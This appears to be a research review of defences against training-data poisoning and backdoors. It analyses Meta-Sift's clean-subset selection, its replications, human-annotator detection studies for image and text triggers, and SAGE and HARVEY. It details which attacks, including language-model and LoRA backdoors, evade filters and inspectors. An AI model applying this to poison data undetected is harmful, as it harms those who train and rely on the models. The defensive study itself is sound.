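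This version drops the two constraints, which creates a problem. Losses are never negative, so giving every image a weight of zero would hold out the whole dataset and leave the model untrained, with a high loss on everything. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by starting with weights close to one and stopping early, while most are still high. At the end, they restore the balance between classes by picking the same number of images from each.

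### Training a sifter

A "sifter" is a classifier paired with a weight network. Training one takes two passes through the dataset. In the first, the warm-up, the classifier trains on everything with all weights equal to one. In the second, the algorithm takes a batch of $n$ images at a time and goes through four steps:

1. In the virtual update, the algorithm works out what the classifier would become after one training step with the current weights. With $\alpha$ as the step size, this trial version is $\theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{S}(L_i(\theta);\psi)\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$.
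2. In gradient sampling, small helper networks choose which of the classifier's last few layers to use in the next step. Tracing the effect of the weights through every layer would be slow.
3. In the meta-update, the algorithm changes $\psi$ to raise the held-out loss of the trial version, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-\mathcal{S}(L_i(\theta');\psi))\,L_i(\theta')$. Changing $\psi$ affects this loss directly, by moving images in or out of the held-out part, and indirectly, by changing what the trial version learned.
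4. In the actual update, the algorithm returns to the original classifier and trains it for one step with the new weights.

The published formula for the meta-update seems to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the gradient, which would lower the held-out loss and tend to shift weight towards the images with the highest loss. This is probably a notation error, but anyone implementing the method from the formulas alone would need to correct it.

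### Ranking the images

Zeng and colleagues train five sifters from different random starting points. For each sifter, they make a copy of the dataset in which every image is randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. The sifter gives each altered image a weight, and they average the five weights for each original image. The images with the highest averages in each class form the base set.

Meta-Sift uses these alterations because they usually don't change a model's predictions for clean images. An image that keeps a high weight across all five versions is therefore more likely to be clean than one whose weight varies.

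A sifter's weight for an image depends only on the loss. If the weight network has learned to give less weight as the loss rises, each sifter ranks images from lowest loss to highest. The early training loss score from the previous section ranks them in the opposite order, because it treats a low loss as a sign of a backdoor. Both use a barely trained model, and the training data contains the poison during the warm-up. Meta-Sift probably works only if it uses the classifier at a stage when the classifier has learned something about the clean classes but little about the poison.

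The recommended settings fit this explanation. *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the guide to the published code, recommends that the classifier be only about 50% accurate on traffic signs after the warm-up, compared with over 90% for a well-trained model.

### Results

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10, the GTSRB traffic signs, the PubFig faces and three 10-class subsets of ImageNet. In all 59 combinations of attack and dataset, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison, so the normalized corruption ratio (NCR) was 0%. Selection with the five outlier scores reached 0% in 3 of 268 tests. Each Meta-Sift result covers three runs, or 3,000 selected images. If selection errors are independent across images, the rule of three gives a contamination rate below about 0.1% for each attack, which is lower than the 0.8% at which I-BAU lost most of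 its benefit.

Some of these zeros are weaker evidence than others. PubFig has 83 classes, so a set of 1,000 images averages 12 per class. If 10% of a class is poisoned, 12 images picked from it at random will all be clean 28% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with less poison, and the NCR was again 0% throughout. The lowest setting for feature-only attacks poisoned 1% of the target class, and 100 images picked at random from that class would all be clean 37% of the time. The original CIFAR-10 tests were much more demanding because they poisoned between 10% and 33% of the target class, so 100 random images would almost never all have been clean.

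The NCR also stayed at 0% when 40% of the target class or of the whole dataset was poisoned. These results are slightly less trustworthy because the same table contains impossible values for some of the outlier scores.

Meta-Sift took 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, 400 on GTSRB and PubFig, and 600 on each ImageNet subset. Zeng and colleagues' claim that it is orders of magnitude faster than existing methods holds only for self-influence, which took about 50 times as long on CIFAR-10. Spectral filtering took 11 times as long as Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 but only about a quarter longer on GTSRB (495 seconds). Early training loss and distance to the class mean were faster than Meta-Sift on every dataset. For the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, Zeng and colleagues propose sifting in small groups of classes, which would take about 17 hours at 600 seconds for every ten classes.

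### What each part contributes

To see which parts of the method matter, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and measured the largest completely clean set that each version could select.

| Number of sifters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images per class | 155 | 274 | 517 | 533 |

A single sifter would have been enough for a base set of 100 images per class. Going from five sifters to ten doubles the computation and adds only 16 images.

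The random alterations matter more. Without them, the largest clean set had 28 images per class, which is too few for a base set of 1,000. Horizontal flips alone raised this to 178, and adding blur to random crops raised it from 333 to 499. Vertical flips alone lowered it to 15, probably because photographs rarely show cars and horses upside down, so flipping makes clean images hard to classify too.

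The alterations did little for the outlier scores, so Meta-Sift seems to need both the sifters and the alterations to get its zeros at 1,000 images. This is probably because the classifier has already learned part of the backdoor by the end of training. A poisoned image with an intact sticker would then have a low loss, but cropping or blurring the sticker leaves a picture of, say, a frog labelled "dog", which has a high loss.

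### Defences with a Meta-Sift base set

Zeng and colleagues then ran the defences from their contamination experiments with the selected sets. Each cell shows the result with a guaranteed clean base set, then with one chosen by Meta-Sift.

| Attack | Frequency detector: poison caught | Neural Cleanse: ASR | I-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.27% → 88.54% | 18.83% → 16.42% | 12.58% → 10.65% |
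| Trojan watermark | 100% → 99.99% | 19.21% → 17.56% | 7.28% → 4.50% |
| Trojan square | 99.80% → 99.78% | 18.34% → 16.88% | 5.30% → 5.62% |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | 100% → 100% | 16.78% → 16.23% | 18.82% → 6.75% |
| $\ell_0$ invisible | 99.99% → 95.38% | 16.33% → 14.98% | 12.82% → 5.77% |

After I-BAU, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets had been 96.55% with a random base set, so the fall to 10.65% is a complete recovery. MNTD recovered too, with an AUC of 99.50% against BadNets and 99.92% against a blended pattern. MW-Net and a similar robust training method, FaMUS, were about as accurate as with a clean validation set. One version of FaMUS needs no clean set, but it trains two networks side by side, and Zeng and colleagues found that it took seven times as much computing.

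The two repair methods mostly did slightly better with Meta-Sift's images than with random clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that images which keep a low loss through cropping and blurring are harder to misclassify by accident, so a pattern that does change the model's prediction on them is more likely to be the real trigger. In support, they report that the triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed using the selected images were better at pushing clean images towards the target class, with an average loss over five runs of 0.277, compared with 0.332 using random images. They could not see a clear difference between the two sets of images.

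A set of unusually easy images may suit other defences less well. A detector that takes its cut-off from the base set would probably flag too many clean images, because Meta-Sift leaves out the harmless images that look strange. The frequency detector's false positive rate could show whether this happens, but Zeng and colleagues report only the share of poison the detector caught.

### How much clean data it can select

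The selected set becomes less pure as it grows. On the traffic-sign dataset, Meta-Sift could pick about 4,000 clean images, 10% of the dataset, under targeted label flipping, and it separated BadNets poison from clean data almost perfectly. Precision against Narcissus stayed high only up to about 2,000 selected images. Zeng and colleagues explain that signs of one type look much alike, so a wrong label stands out, whereas Narcissus leaves the label correct.

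The Meta-Sift paper estimates that the method can reliably select about 5% of a dataset. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, more than most defences require but too few to train an accurate classifier. Keeping several sifters and several altered copies of the dataset also takes a lot of memory.

The method breaks down when half the data is poisoned. The NCR on CIFAR-10 then ranged from 24% to 63%, depending on the attack, so 12% to 32% of the images selected from the attacked classes were poisoned. In the example with numbers, a class containing 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 would give the same score whichever half the method trained on. Zeng and colleagues consider such an attack impractical because an attacker would need to control about 200 million of CLIP's 400 million training pairs. However, poisoning a majority of one small class would be enough, and would take far fewer examples.

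A defender with a new dataset also has to choose Meta-Sift's settings without knowing which images are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues recommend planting known poison with a Narcissus attack at a 10% poison ratio, then running Meta-Sift and adjusting the settings until it selects none of the planted images. They chose Narcissus because it was the stealthiest effective attack they had found.

This gives the defender something to measure, which the outlier scores in the previous section did not. But it shows only that the settings stop Narcissus. Whether they also stop the real attack depends on how similar the two attacks are. A defender who tries many settings may also find one that reaches zero by luck, so it would be sensible to check the chosen settings on a second batch of planted poison that wasn't used for tuning.

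All of these tests involved image classification. Text has no obvious equivalent of a slight crop or a blur, and without such alterations Meta-Sift found only 28 clean images per class. A version for text would need some other way of changing an example without changing its meaning.

### Tests with disguised poison

Abad and colleagues recommend always testing a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works, and note that researchers do not always do this. Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the method in full and had access to the whole training set.

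The poisoned images were disguised to target a model trained on clean data in one test and the sifters in the other. All of the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected were clean in every case, but the disguises also changed how well the attacks worked.

| Attack | ASR without disguise | ASR when disguised against a clean model | ASR when disguised against the sifters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | 27.56% | 6.35% | 45.71% |
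| Narcissus | 100% | 5.78% | 9.81% |
| BadNets | 95.78% | 88.92% | 91.64% |

Narcissus, the only feature-only attack here, became nearly harmless in both tests, so keeping it out of the base set mattered little. The tests therefore can't show what would happen with a feature-only attack that stayed effective under its disguise. Label flipping also lost most of its effect in the first test.

The other three results are better evidence, since the attacks still worked and Meta-Sift excluded their poisoned samples. Two involve BadNets, which was the easiest attack to separate on the traffic signs. The third is label flipping in the second test, where the disguise made the attack stronger.

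In the first test, the disguise reduced the clean model's average loss on the poisoned images from 5.1 to 0.0015, about the same as on its own training data. Poison that a clean model predicts this well should be able to get past the method. The disguised images did get higher weights than they had without the disguise, but not high enough to be selected. Zeng and colleagues explain this by arguing that any manipulation still shifts the data away from the clean distribution. A simpler possibility is that the disguise was fitted closely to one model and did not work on five newly trained sifters, which were given cropped and blurred copies.

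The second test supports the same conclusion. When Zeng and colleagues applied the original five sifters to the disguised data, everything the sifters selected from the target class was poisoned. The selection stayed clean only because defenders train new sifters on the data they receive. An attacker who allowed for this retraining might do better. Zeng and colleagues leave the design of such an attack as an open question, and no one seems to have published one since.

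### Attempts to reproduce the results

The closest thing to a direct replication of Meta-Sift is a check by USENIX Security, the conference where it appeared in 2023. Researchers with papers at the conference can submit their code to a committee, which awards badges. According to secartifacts' *Results*, which lists the outcomes, Meta-Sift received all three badges: Artifacts Available, Artifacts Functional and Results Reproduced. That year, 96 papers received the Results Reproduced badge.

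The badge covers less than its name suggests, because evaluators worked with the code the authors supplied and discussed problems with them, according to secartifacts. Zeng and colleagues asked the evaluators to sift only the traffic signs, against label flipping, Narcissus and BadNets, and strongly recommended running the code on the authors' server. The badge is good evidence that the code produces the published zeros in those three cases, but little evidence about the other 56 or about whether someone who reimplemented the method from scratch would get the same results.

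Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Secure Transfer Learning*, where they tested Meta-Sift in a different setting. Their defender trains only a small three-layer classifier on top of an unchanged image encoder that someone else trained. They had each method select the safest 1% of every class, then counted the poisoned images among those selected from the target class. These are some of Meta-Sift's results at five poison ratios.

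| Share of target class poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 0 of 55 | 0 of 58 | 10 of 62 | 0 of 66 | 68 of 71 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG (feature-only) | 5 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GTSRB, blended pattern | 2 of 25 | 3 of 26 | 9 of 28 | 16 of 30 | 9 of 32 |

Most of these selections were far too contaminated to use. The 68 poisoned images in the first row would make up about 13% of the CIFAR-10 selection, whereas Zeng and colleagues had found no poison with a similar attack on a class that was one-third poisoned. Spectral signatures, one of the scores Meta-Sift had beaten, never let through more than three poisoned images against the blended pattern on CIFAR-10. The jump from 0 poisoned images at 25% to 68 at 30% also suggests that results can vary sharply between runs.

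The different setting may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier on top of a pretrained encoder learns both clean and poisoned images faster than a network trained from scratch, so there may be no stage at which it has learned the clean classes but not the poison. Their loss curves only partly support this. The classifier learned BadNets poison about as fast as clean data, but it learned the blended poison more slowly, which should have helped Meta-Sift.

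These results come from a team with a competing method. For each class, their method groups the images at every layer of the network, keeps those in the largest group at every layer, and prefers images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. It selected a completely clean set in 212 of 225 tests. When the team expanded the selection to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it contained at most two poisoned images in any of seven attacks. Like Meta-Sift, the method assumes that poisoned images are a minority in each class.

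### Using the ranking in reverse

In October 2026, Han and colleagues included Meta-Sift among the defences they compared with SAGE, but used it as a filter, discarding the 1,000 images at the bottom of its ranking and training on the rest. The CIFAR-10 datasets contained 500 poisoned images from one of three feature-only attacks, at three strengths. On average, the discarded images included 24 to 105 of the 500, depending on the attack and its strength, compared with 10 expected if the images were discarded at random. On Tiny ImageNet, they included 3.3 of 250 poisoned images, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

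This makes Meta-Sift poor at filtering out poison, but it doesn't show that Meta-Sift is poor at selecting a clean base set. Filtering requires the poison to be at the bottom of the ranking, while selecting a base set only requires it to be absent from the top. In the earlier example with a subtle poisoned 4, discarding the lowest-ranked number would remove the clean 8 and leave the poisoned 4, but picking the two highest-ranked numbers would give two clean ones. Han and colleagues did not report how many poisoned images were in the top 1,000.

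Their counts leave room for doubt, because even in the best case 395 poisoned images remained among the 49,000 they kept. If those were spread evenly, the top 1,000 would contain about eight, the number at which I-BAU failed. The three attacks were Feature Collision (Poison Frogs), Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching. They also work differently from most of the attacks in the original tests, which included only Feature Collision of the three.

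The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Discarding Meta-Sift's bottom 1,000 images cut the success of the weakest version of Gradient Matching from 75% to 20%, although it removed only 24 of the 500 poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.1%, a surprisingly large drop after losing 2% of the training data. The other defences show a similar drop against this attack, including Deep k-NN, which removed only about 200 images. The defended and undefended models may therefore have differed in more than the images removed, so the removal counts are a safer measure of how well Meta-Sift's ranking identified poisoned images.

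## Studies of human inspection

A defender who doesn't trust automated selection can have people inspect the data instead. Researchers have traditionally treated this as the last line of defence against poisoning. Zeng and colleagues hired professional data labellers to test how well it works.

### The 48-annotator study

The study used 16 datasets, one for each of 16 attacks. Each dataset had 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Forty-eight annotators from three data-labelling companies took part, with three assigned to each dataset. Each annotator inspected only one dataset, so they could not apply what they had learned about one trigger to another. Annotators viewed the images with their labels on a web page and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

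One label-only attack gave images a random wrong label. Five feature-only attacks changed the image but not its label: the label-consistent attack, a hidden-trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus. The other ten changed both, using triggers such as a pasted patch, a reflection, a slight warp or a pattern computed separately for each image.

The professional annotators wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. They missed about 8% of the label-only poison, 10.8% of the label-feature poison and over 86% of the feature-only poison. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%, so the annotators did only slightly better than chance on feature-only attacks. Some of their false alarms may have been reasonable, since published benchmarks contain label errors.

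Label-feature poison was no easier to find than label-only poison, even though it offers two clues instead of one. The label-only figure comes from just three people, so the difference may be noise. Another possible explanation is that the attacks altered images from all ten classes, so about a tenth of the altered images would already have belonged to the attacker's target class and kept a correct label.

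### What one inspector leaves behind

The contamination formula converts these error rates into the number of poisoned images in a base set. The table assumes that 10% of the data is poisoned, as in the study, so 1,000 images picked without inspection would include about 100 poisoned ones. The last column assumes that three inspectors make independent errors and that an image is rejected if any of them flags it.

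| Kind of poison | Missed by one inspector | Poisoned images per 1,000 passed by one inspector | Per 1,000 passed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 8.3% | 10 | 0.09 |
| Label-feature | 10.8% | 13 | 0.19 |
| Feature-only | 86% | 95 | 86 |

I-BAU lost most of its benefit with 8 poisoned images in 1,000, and a single inspector would leave more than that in every one of these cases. The comparison is rough, because the I-BAU test used traffic signs and the annotators looked at CIFAR-10. The frequency detector was tested on CIFAR-10, so it allows a closer comparison. One poisoned image in a base set of 100 ruined the detector. If a single inspector had approved those 100 images, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one carried label-feature poison.

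People still did far better than the outlier scores when labels were wrong. Their normalized corruption ratio (NCR, where lower is better) on label-feature poison works out at 13%, compared with 72% for the best outlier score against BadNets on CIFAR-10. On feature-only poison, people did worse than spectral filtering, with an NCR of about 95% compared with 60% for spectral filtering against Narcissus.

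At a poison ratio of 1%, the same error rates would leave about 1 poisoned image per 1,000 for label-feature attacks, or 9 to 10 for feature-only attacks. The error rates might rise, though, because an annotator who has looked at several hundred harmless pictures in a row may stop looking carefully.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that inspectors only accept or reject each image, whereas Meta-Sift ranks them. A random 100 of the accepted images are therefore no purer, on average, than the accepted images as a whole. Asking annotators how confident they were might solve this, but the study did not test it.

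### Three inspectors instead of one

If three people must approve every image and their errors are independent, their pass rates multiply. Only $0.108^3$, or 0.13%, of the label-feature poison gets past all three, along with $0.9087^3$, or 75%, of the clean images. Contamination falls to about 0.02%, and a base set of 1,000 images would be completely clean about 83% of the time. A quarter of the clean images are discarded, which is acceptable for a small base set.

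Having three inspectors check each image does little against feature-only poison. About 64% of it passes all three, and contamination falls only to 8.6%. Getting below the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed would take 48 independent inspectors per image, who would also reject 99% of the clean images. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, that would leave around 450 clean images, too few for a base set of 1,000.

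The independence assumption is also doubtful. If a trigger is too faint for one person to see, it is probably too faint for the next. Similarly, everyone may miss a cat labelled "dog" if the picture is blurred enough. Suppose nobody notices 5% of the label-feature poison, and inspectors miss enough of the rest to keep the average miss rate at 10.8%. Three inspectors would then leave about 7 poisoned images per 1,000, about 40 times as many as under the independence assumption and nearly as many as were enough to defeat I-BAU.

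The 10.8% is an average over ten attacks, so extra inspectors would also help less against the harder attacks than the average suggests. Three people inspected each dataset, so Zeng and colleagues could have counted the poisoned images that all three missed, but they published only averages and standard deviations.

### Inspectors who know what to look for

Several features of the study may have led it to underestimate how well annotators can do. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues name image resolution as something to investigate. They also don't mention training the annotators to recognise triggers or giving them tools to enhance the images.

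In an earlier experiment, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, explained to 40 people how a backdoor attack worked and what its traces looked like, then asked them which of 50 images were genuine. The images were 25 pictures of traffic signs and a backdoored copy of each. Nguyen and Tran repeated this for five triggers. The last column of the table shows what the contamination formula gives for their results, again with 10% of the data poisoned.

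| Trigger | Backdoored images accepted as genuine | Genuine images rejected | Poisoned images per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 10 |
| Second picture blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 49 |

SIG and ReFool were designed as feature-only attacks, yet these volunteers caught more than 97% of their images. The 86% miss rate therefore applies to the five attacks that Zeng and colleagues chose, not to every attack that leaves labels correct, and perhaps only to people who haven't been told what to look for.

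The traffic-sign test was easier than a real inspection in other ways. Half the images were backdoored, and each backdoored image appeared in the same set of 50 as its original. Most importantly, the volunteers knew which attack had been used.

Volunteers detected Nguyen and Tran's warping attack better than chance, rejecting 61% of the warped signs and only 17% of the genuine ones. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% of warped signs that volunteers accepted as not far from the 50% expected from guessing, which understates how well the volunteers did. The two warped signs that people spotted most often were a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. A traffic sign has a known shape, which makes a small distortion easier to notice than it would be in a photo of a dog.

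### Larger images

Higher resolution does not necessarily help people spot poisoned images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a feature-only attack on training images made with an image generator. Twenty participants were briefed on typical triggers, then shown groups of five images and asked which one was poisoned, a task where guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

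The participants were wrong 80.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% on larger ImageNet images and 79.5% on larger images of cars. They knew that exactly one image in each group was poisoned, but this gave them no measurable advantage. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the CIFAR-10 images, 72% on ImageNet and 40% on the cars.

So small images can't fully explain why the annotators failed on feature-only poison. People can see some triggers if they know about them, but they can't see others even with a briefing and a good picture.

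Everyone who ran these tests had a reason to want inspectors to fail. Nguyen and Tran, like Xiang and colleagues, were presenting new attacks, and Zeng and colleagues were presenting an automated alternative to inspection. The exact numbers therefore warrant some caution, although Nguyen and Tran did publish the high detection rates for older triggers.

### Slower and better-equipped inspection

Han and colleagues conclude from the 48-annotator study that rapid visual screening can't verify a base set. They call for careful examination of each example and suggest that data forensics and investigations of past incidents can supply verified examples. Their method takes the expert's verdicts as given, so its good results don't show that an expert could reach those verdicts.

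It is also unclear what such an expert would look at. Nguyen and Tran's paper makes faint triggers obvious with a magnified map of the differences between each poisoned image and its original. An inspector who has only the poisoned image can't make that map. Tools that don't need the original, such as the frequency transform used by the frequency detector, might reveal some triggers, but none of these experiments gave inspectors such a tool.

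### Poisoned text

Poison is harder to hide in text than in images, because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by an invisible amount. The crudest text triggers are easy to find. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) mixed 40 poisoned film-review sentences with 160 normal ones and asked three annotators whether a person had written each sentence or a machine had altered it. They took the majority answer for each sentence.

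The annotators' success varied widely across the three triggers. The published accuracy scores imply that they caught 29 of the 40 poisoned sentences when the trigger was out-of-place words, about 38 of 40 when it was an inserted sentence, and only about 2 of 40 when it was a grammatical structure, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." With the grammatical trigger, about 19% of the sentences they approved would still be poisoned, compared with 20% before inspection.

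Majority voting probably lowered the annotators' measured detection rate. A sentence that only one of the three found suspicious counted as normal, but a defender building a base set would have discarded it. The annotators also judged only whether the writing was natural. Because these attacks switched labels, checking whether each label fitted its sentence might have caught poisoned sentences that read naturally.

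Later tests of the same grammatical trigger contradict this result. In *BITE* (2022), human judges found it the most suspicious of three text attacks and the one whose labels matched the text least often. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) used the trigger with correct labels, and people still caught 62% of the poisoned reviews.

The quality of the rewriting may explain much of the difference. *BITE* attributes the bad text to the assumption that any sentence can be rewritten to fit one structure, which rarely works for long sentences. Qi and colleagues had discarded rewrites with repeated words or very unlikely wording. In one of You and Lowd's examples, a dismissive review of a "harmless diversion" becomes "If it's routine, it's not there", which hardly makes sense.

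More natural triggers were harder to find. You and Lowd compared four attacks that keep labels correct, and the share of poisoned reviews that people missed rose as the trigger became less conspicuous:

| Trigger | Missed by people |
|---|---|
| An inserted sentence | 22% |
| A grammatical structure | 38% |
| The style of a tweet, including hashtags | 54% |
| A single trait of that style, such as casual wording | 64% |

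Even the last figure is well below the 86% for feature-only images. But readers can't tell from the table how clean an inspected dataset would be, because it doesn't give the false alarm rate for each attack. You and Lowd also found that automated measures of text quality are a poor substitute for human judges. The inserted sentence, the trigger that people found most easily, scored best on one of these measures.

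*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes a similar test, again with 40 poisoned and 160 clean samples. Its attack replaces words with synonyms and leaves the label correct, and annotators found it harder to identify than the two comparison attacks. Three annotators also checked the labels of 300 poisoned examples, and the synonym attack had the highest share of correct labels. An inspector who looks mainly for wrong labels would therefore find few of its examples suspicious.

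*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a multiple-choice test like the one for generated images. In it, 34 students tried to pick out the one text in five that would set off a backdoor in a language model. With one sentence-based trigger, 97% chose correctly, and 44% did after the researchers reworded the text to sound more natural. When the trigger was the topic of the text, the students did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Each percentage is based on only 34 answers, so results slightly below 20% probably mean that the students were guessing.

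Knowing the trigger may not help inspectors either. In Xue, Zhang and Xie's *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), a particular name triggers the backdoor, but the poisoned training sentences are fluent, use ordinary words and don't contain the name. Searching the data for the name would therefore find none of them.

### Inspection by AI models

AI models could inspect far more data than people can, but there is little evidence on how well they would do it. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how natural poisoned images looked when a company logo was worked into the scene. These ratings don't measure detection, because an image can look natural and still be poisoned. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4o.

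None of these studies compared people working alone with people assisted by a model. A model should help most if it detects things that people miss, such as a faint pattern shared by hundreds of images that an annotator sees one at a time. Three runs of the same model are unlikely to work as well as three separate inspectors, because the model would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

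## Experiments on defences that do without a pure base set

A defender who can't rely on software or people to select a large clean set can look for a defence that needs less clean data. Some recent methods work with a couple of dozen verified images, and others use none. Each still relies on something an attacker might get round, such as an expert's judgement, the speed at which models learn poisoned data, or a pretrained model from elsewhere.

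### Confirmed poison as well as clean examples

A clean set only shows a defender what normal data look like, so anything unusual becomes suspect. Han and colleagues argue that a few confirmed poisoned images are more useful, because they show where in the data the attack lies. Their method, SAGE, compares every training image with 22 images that an expert has checked, of which 20 are clean (two from each CIFAR-10 class) and two are poisoned.

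A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them, so SAGE does not train on them. Instead, it trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to turn images into lists of 256 numbers, with images of the same class close together. The 22 verified images then vote on each training image $x$:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between $x$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger $\tau$ gives the closest images more weight in the vote. SAGE removes $x$ if the result is at least 0.5.

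An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 9%. To reach 50%, it has to be much more similar to the confirmed poison than to most of the clean images. Both poisoned images come from the class the attacker tampered with, say dogs, so a harmless dog also resembles them more than it resembles a clean truck. Only the clean dogs can keep its score low. This would explain why SAGE depends so much on class balance, since 20 clean images drawn at random include no dog 12% of the time. With random draws, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisoned images to find as much poison as it found with two when the clean set was balanced.

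Han and colleagues tested SAGE on feature-only attacks. The first three in the table are triggerless, meaning they are designed to make the model misclassify one particular image. The ranges cover three attack strengths. Tests used CIFAR-10 except where noted.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR after SAGE | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 of 500 | 272–506 |
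| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 of 500 | 336–358 |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 of 500 | 331–417 |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 10% | 126 of 250 | 61 |
| Narcissus (backdoor) | 91% | 13% | not published | not published |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% | 27% | not published | not published |
| Wicked Oddities, stripes | 94% | 34% | not published | not published |
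| Wicked Oddities, blended pattern | 94% | 46% | not published | not published |

Against the triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found nearly all the poison. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, which hardly matters to someone who wants a base set. After the middle-strength Gradient Matching attack, a random 1,000 of the remaining images would contain 0.4 poisoned ones on average and would be completely clean about two-thirds of the time. (The table shows more clean images removed than the 180 to 220 in the separate class-balance test. Han and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

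The other results are weaker. Each triggerless attack success rate comes from 20 trials, so the fall from 30% to 10% on Tiny ImageNet is from six successes to two and could be chance. The backdoors still worked in 13% to 46% of cases. One possible reason is that Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope push all their poisoned images towards the features of a single target, gathering them in one place, although SAGE also caught Gradient Matching, which does not do this.

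Finding the two poisoned images may require checking far more than 22 images. At a poison ratio of 1%, an inspector checking images at random would need about 200 to find two. One who missed 86% of the poison, as professional annotators did with feature-only attacks, would need about 1,400. The search is a tenth as long if an incident has already revealed the affected class and 10% of that class is poisoned. SAGE therefore suits a defender cleaning up after a known attack better than one trying to find out whether an attack has happened.

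The expert also has to be right about the clean images, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if some of them are poisoned. The formula gives a rough idea if we assume that the poisoned images are all equally similar to one another and far from everything else. If one of the 20 "clean" images is actually poisoned, the vote on each poisoned image falls from nearly 100% to about two-thirds, so SAGE still removes it. If two are poisoned, the vote falls to just under half and SAGE keeps all the poisoned images. With ordinary annotators and a class that is 10% poisoned, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the two images from that class is poisoned, and a 1% chance that both are.

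### Splitting the data during training

Other methods need no verified images because they assume that a model learns poison faster than clean data. Li and colleagues developed one such method, anti-backdoor learning, in 2021. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes its three steps. The defender trains a model for 20 epochs and sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, continues training on the rest, and then trains the model to get the isolated 1% wrong. This last step, called unlearning, works because a small sample that is mostly poison is enough to remove the poisoned association from the model.

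In the first step, training pushes the loss back up when it falls below a chosen level. This keeps most clean examples near that level, while the loss on poisoned examples falls further. The best level depends on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six levels for each attack and kept the one that worked best, but a real defender couldn't do this without knowing the trigger. Even with the best of the six levels, the warping attack WaNet succeeded 56% of the time on CIFAR-10.

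Their own method, HARVEY, tries to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible. They argue that recognising poison is an easier task than recognising clean data, so a model that knows little except the backdoor should be a good detector of it. HARVEY scores each image by

$$\ell(x) = C\,\bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label and $C$ is a constant. Unlike the usual loss, this one has a maximum, so the defender can always split the data at $C/2$, the point where the model gives the label a 50% chance. The method has four stages:

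1. An ordinary model trains on everything for 20 epochs, and the half of the images with the lowest loss become the first suspects.
2. A new model trains on the suspects and unlearns the remaining images. It then scores the whole dataset, and the lowest-scoring half of the images below the cut-off become the next suspects. HARVEY repeats this for 20 rounds.
3. By the end, the model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also flags most clean images in the target class. The model from the first round still recognises some of them as clean, so HARVEY uses it to rescue them.
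4. A final model trains from scratch on the images judged clean.

On CIFAR-10 with a standard network, HARVEY removed over 98% of the poison from each of six attacks, most of them run at a 10% poison ratio. It also removed roughly 1,600 to 4,000 clean images each time. Five of the six cleaned datasets were at most 0.02% poisoned. The sixth, from the WaNet attack, was 0.17% poisoned, so a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 2 poisoned ones. The attack success rate fell below 2% for all six. Replacing the bounded loss with the usual one lowered accuracy on clean images from about 93% to between 84% and 90% in four tests, because HARVEY then removed too many clean images.

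Unlike Meta-Sift, HARVEY does not seem to need poison to be a minority of each class. In one Tiny ImageNet test, every image in the target class was poisoned, and HARVEY still removed 99% of them. This leaves almost no images in that class, so the remaining data would not give a defender a balanced base set.

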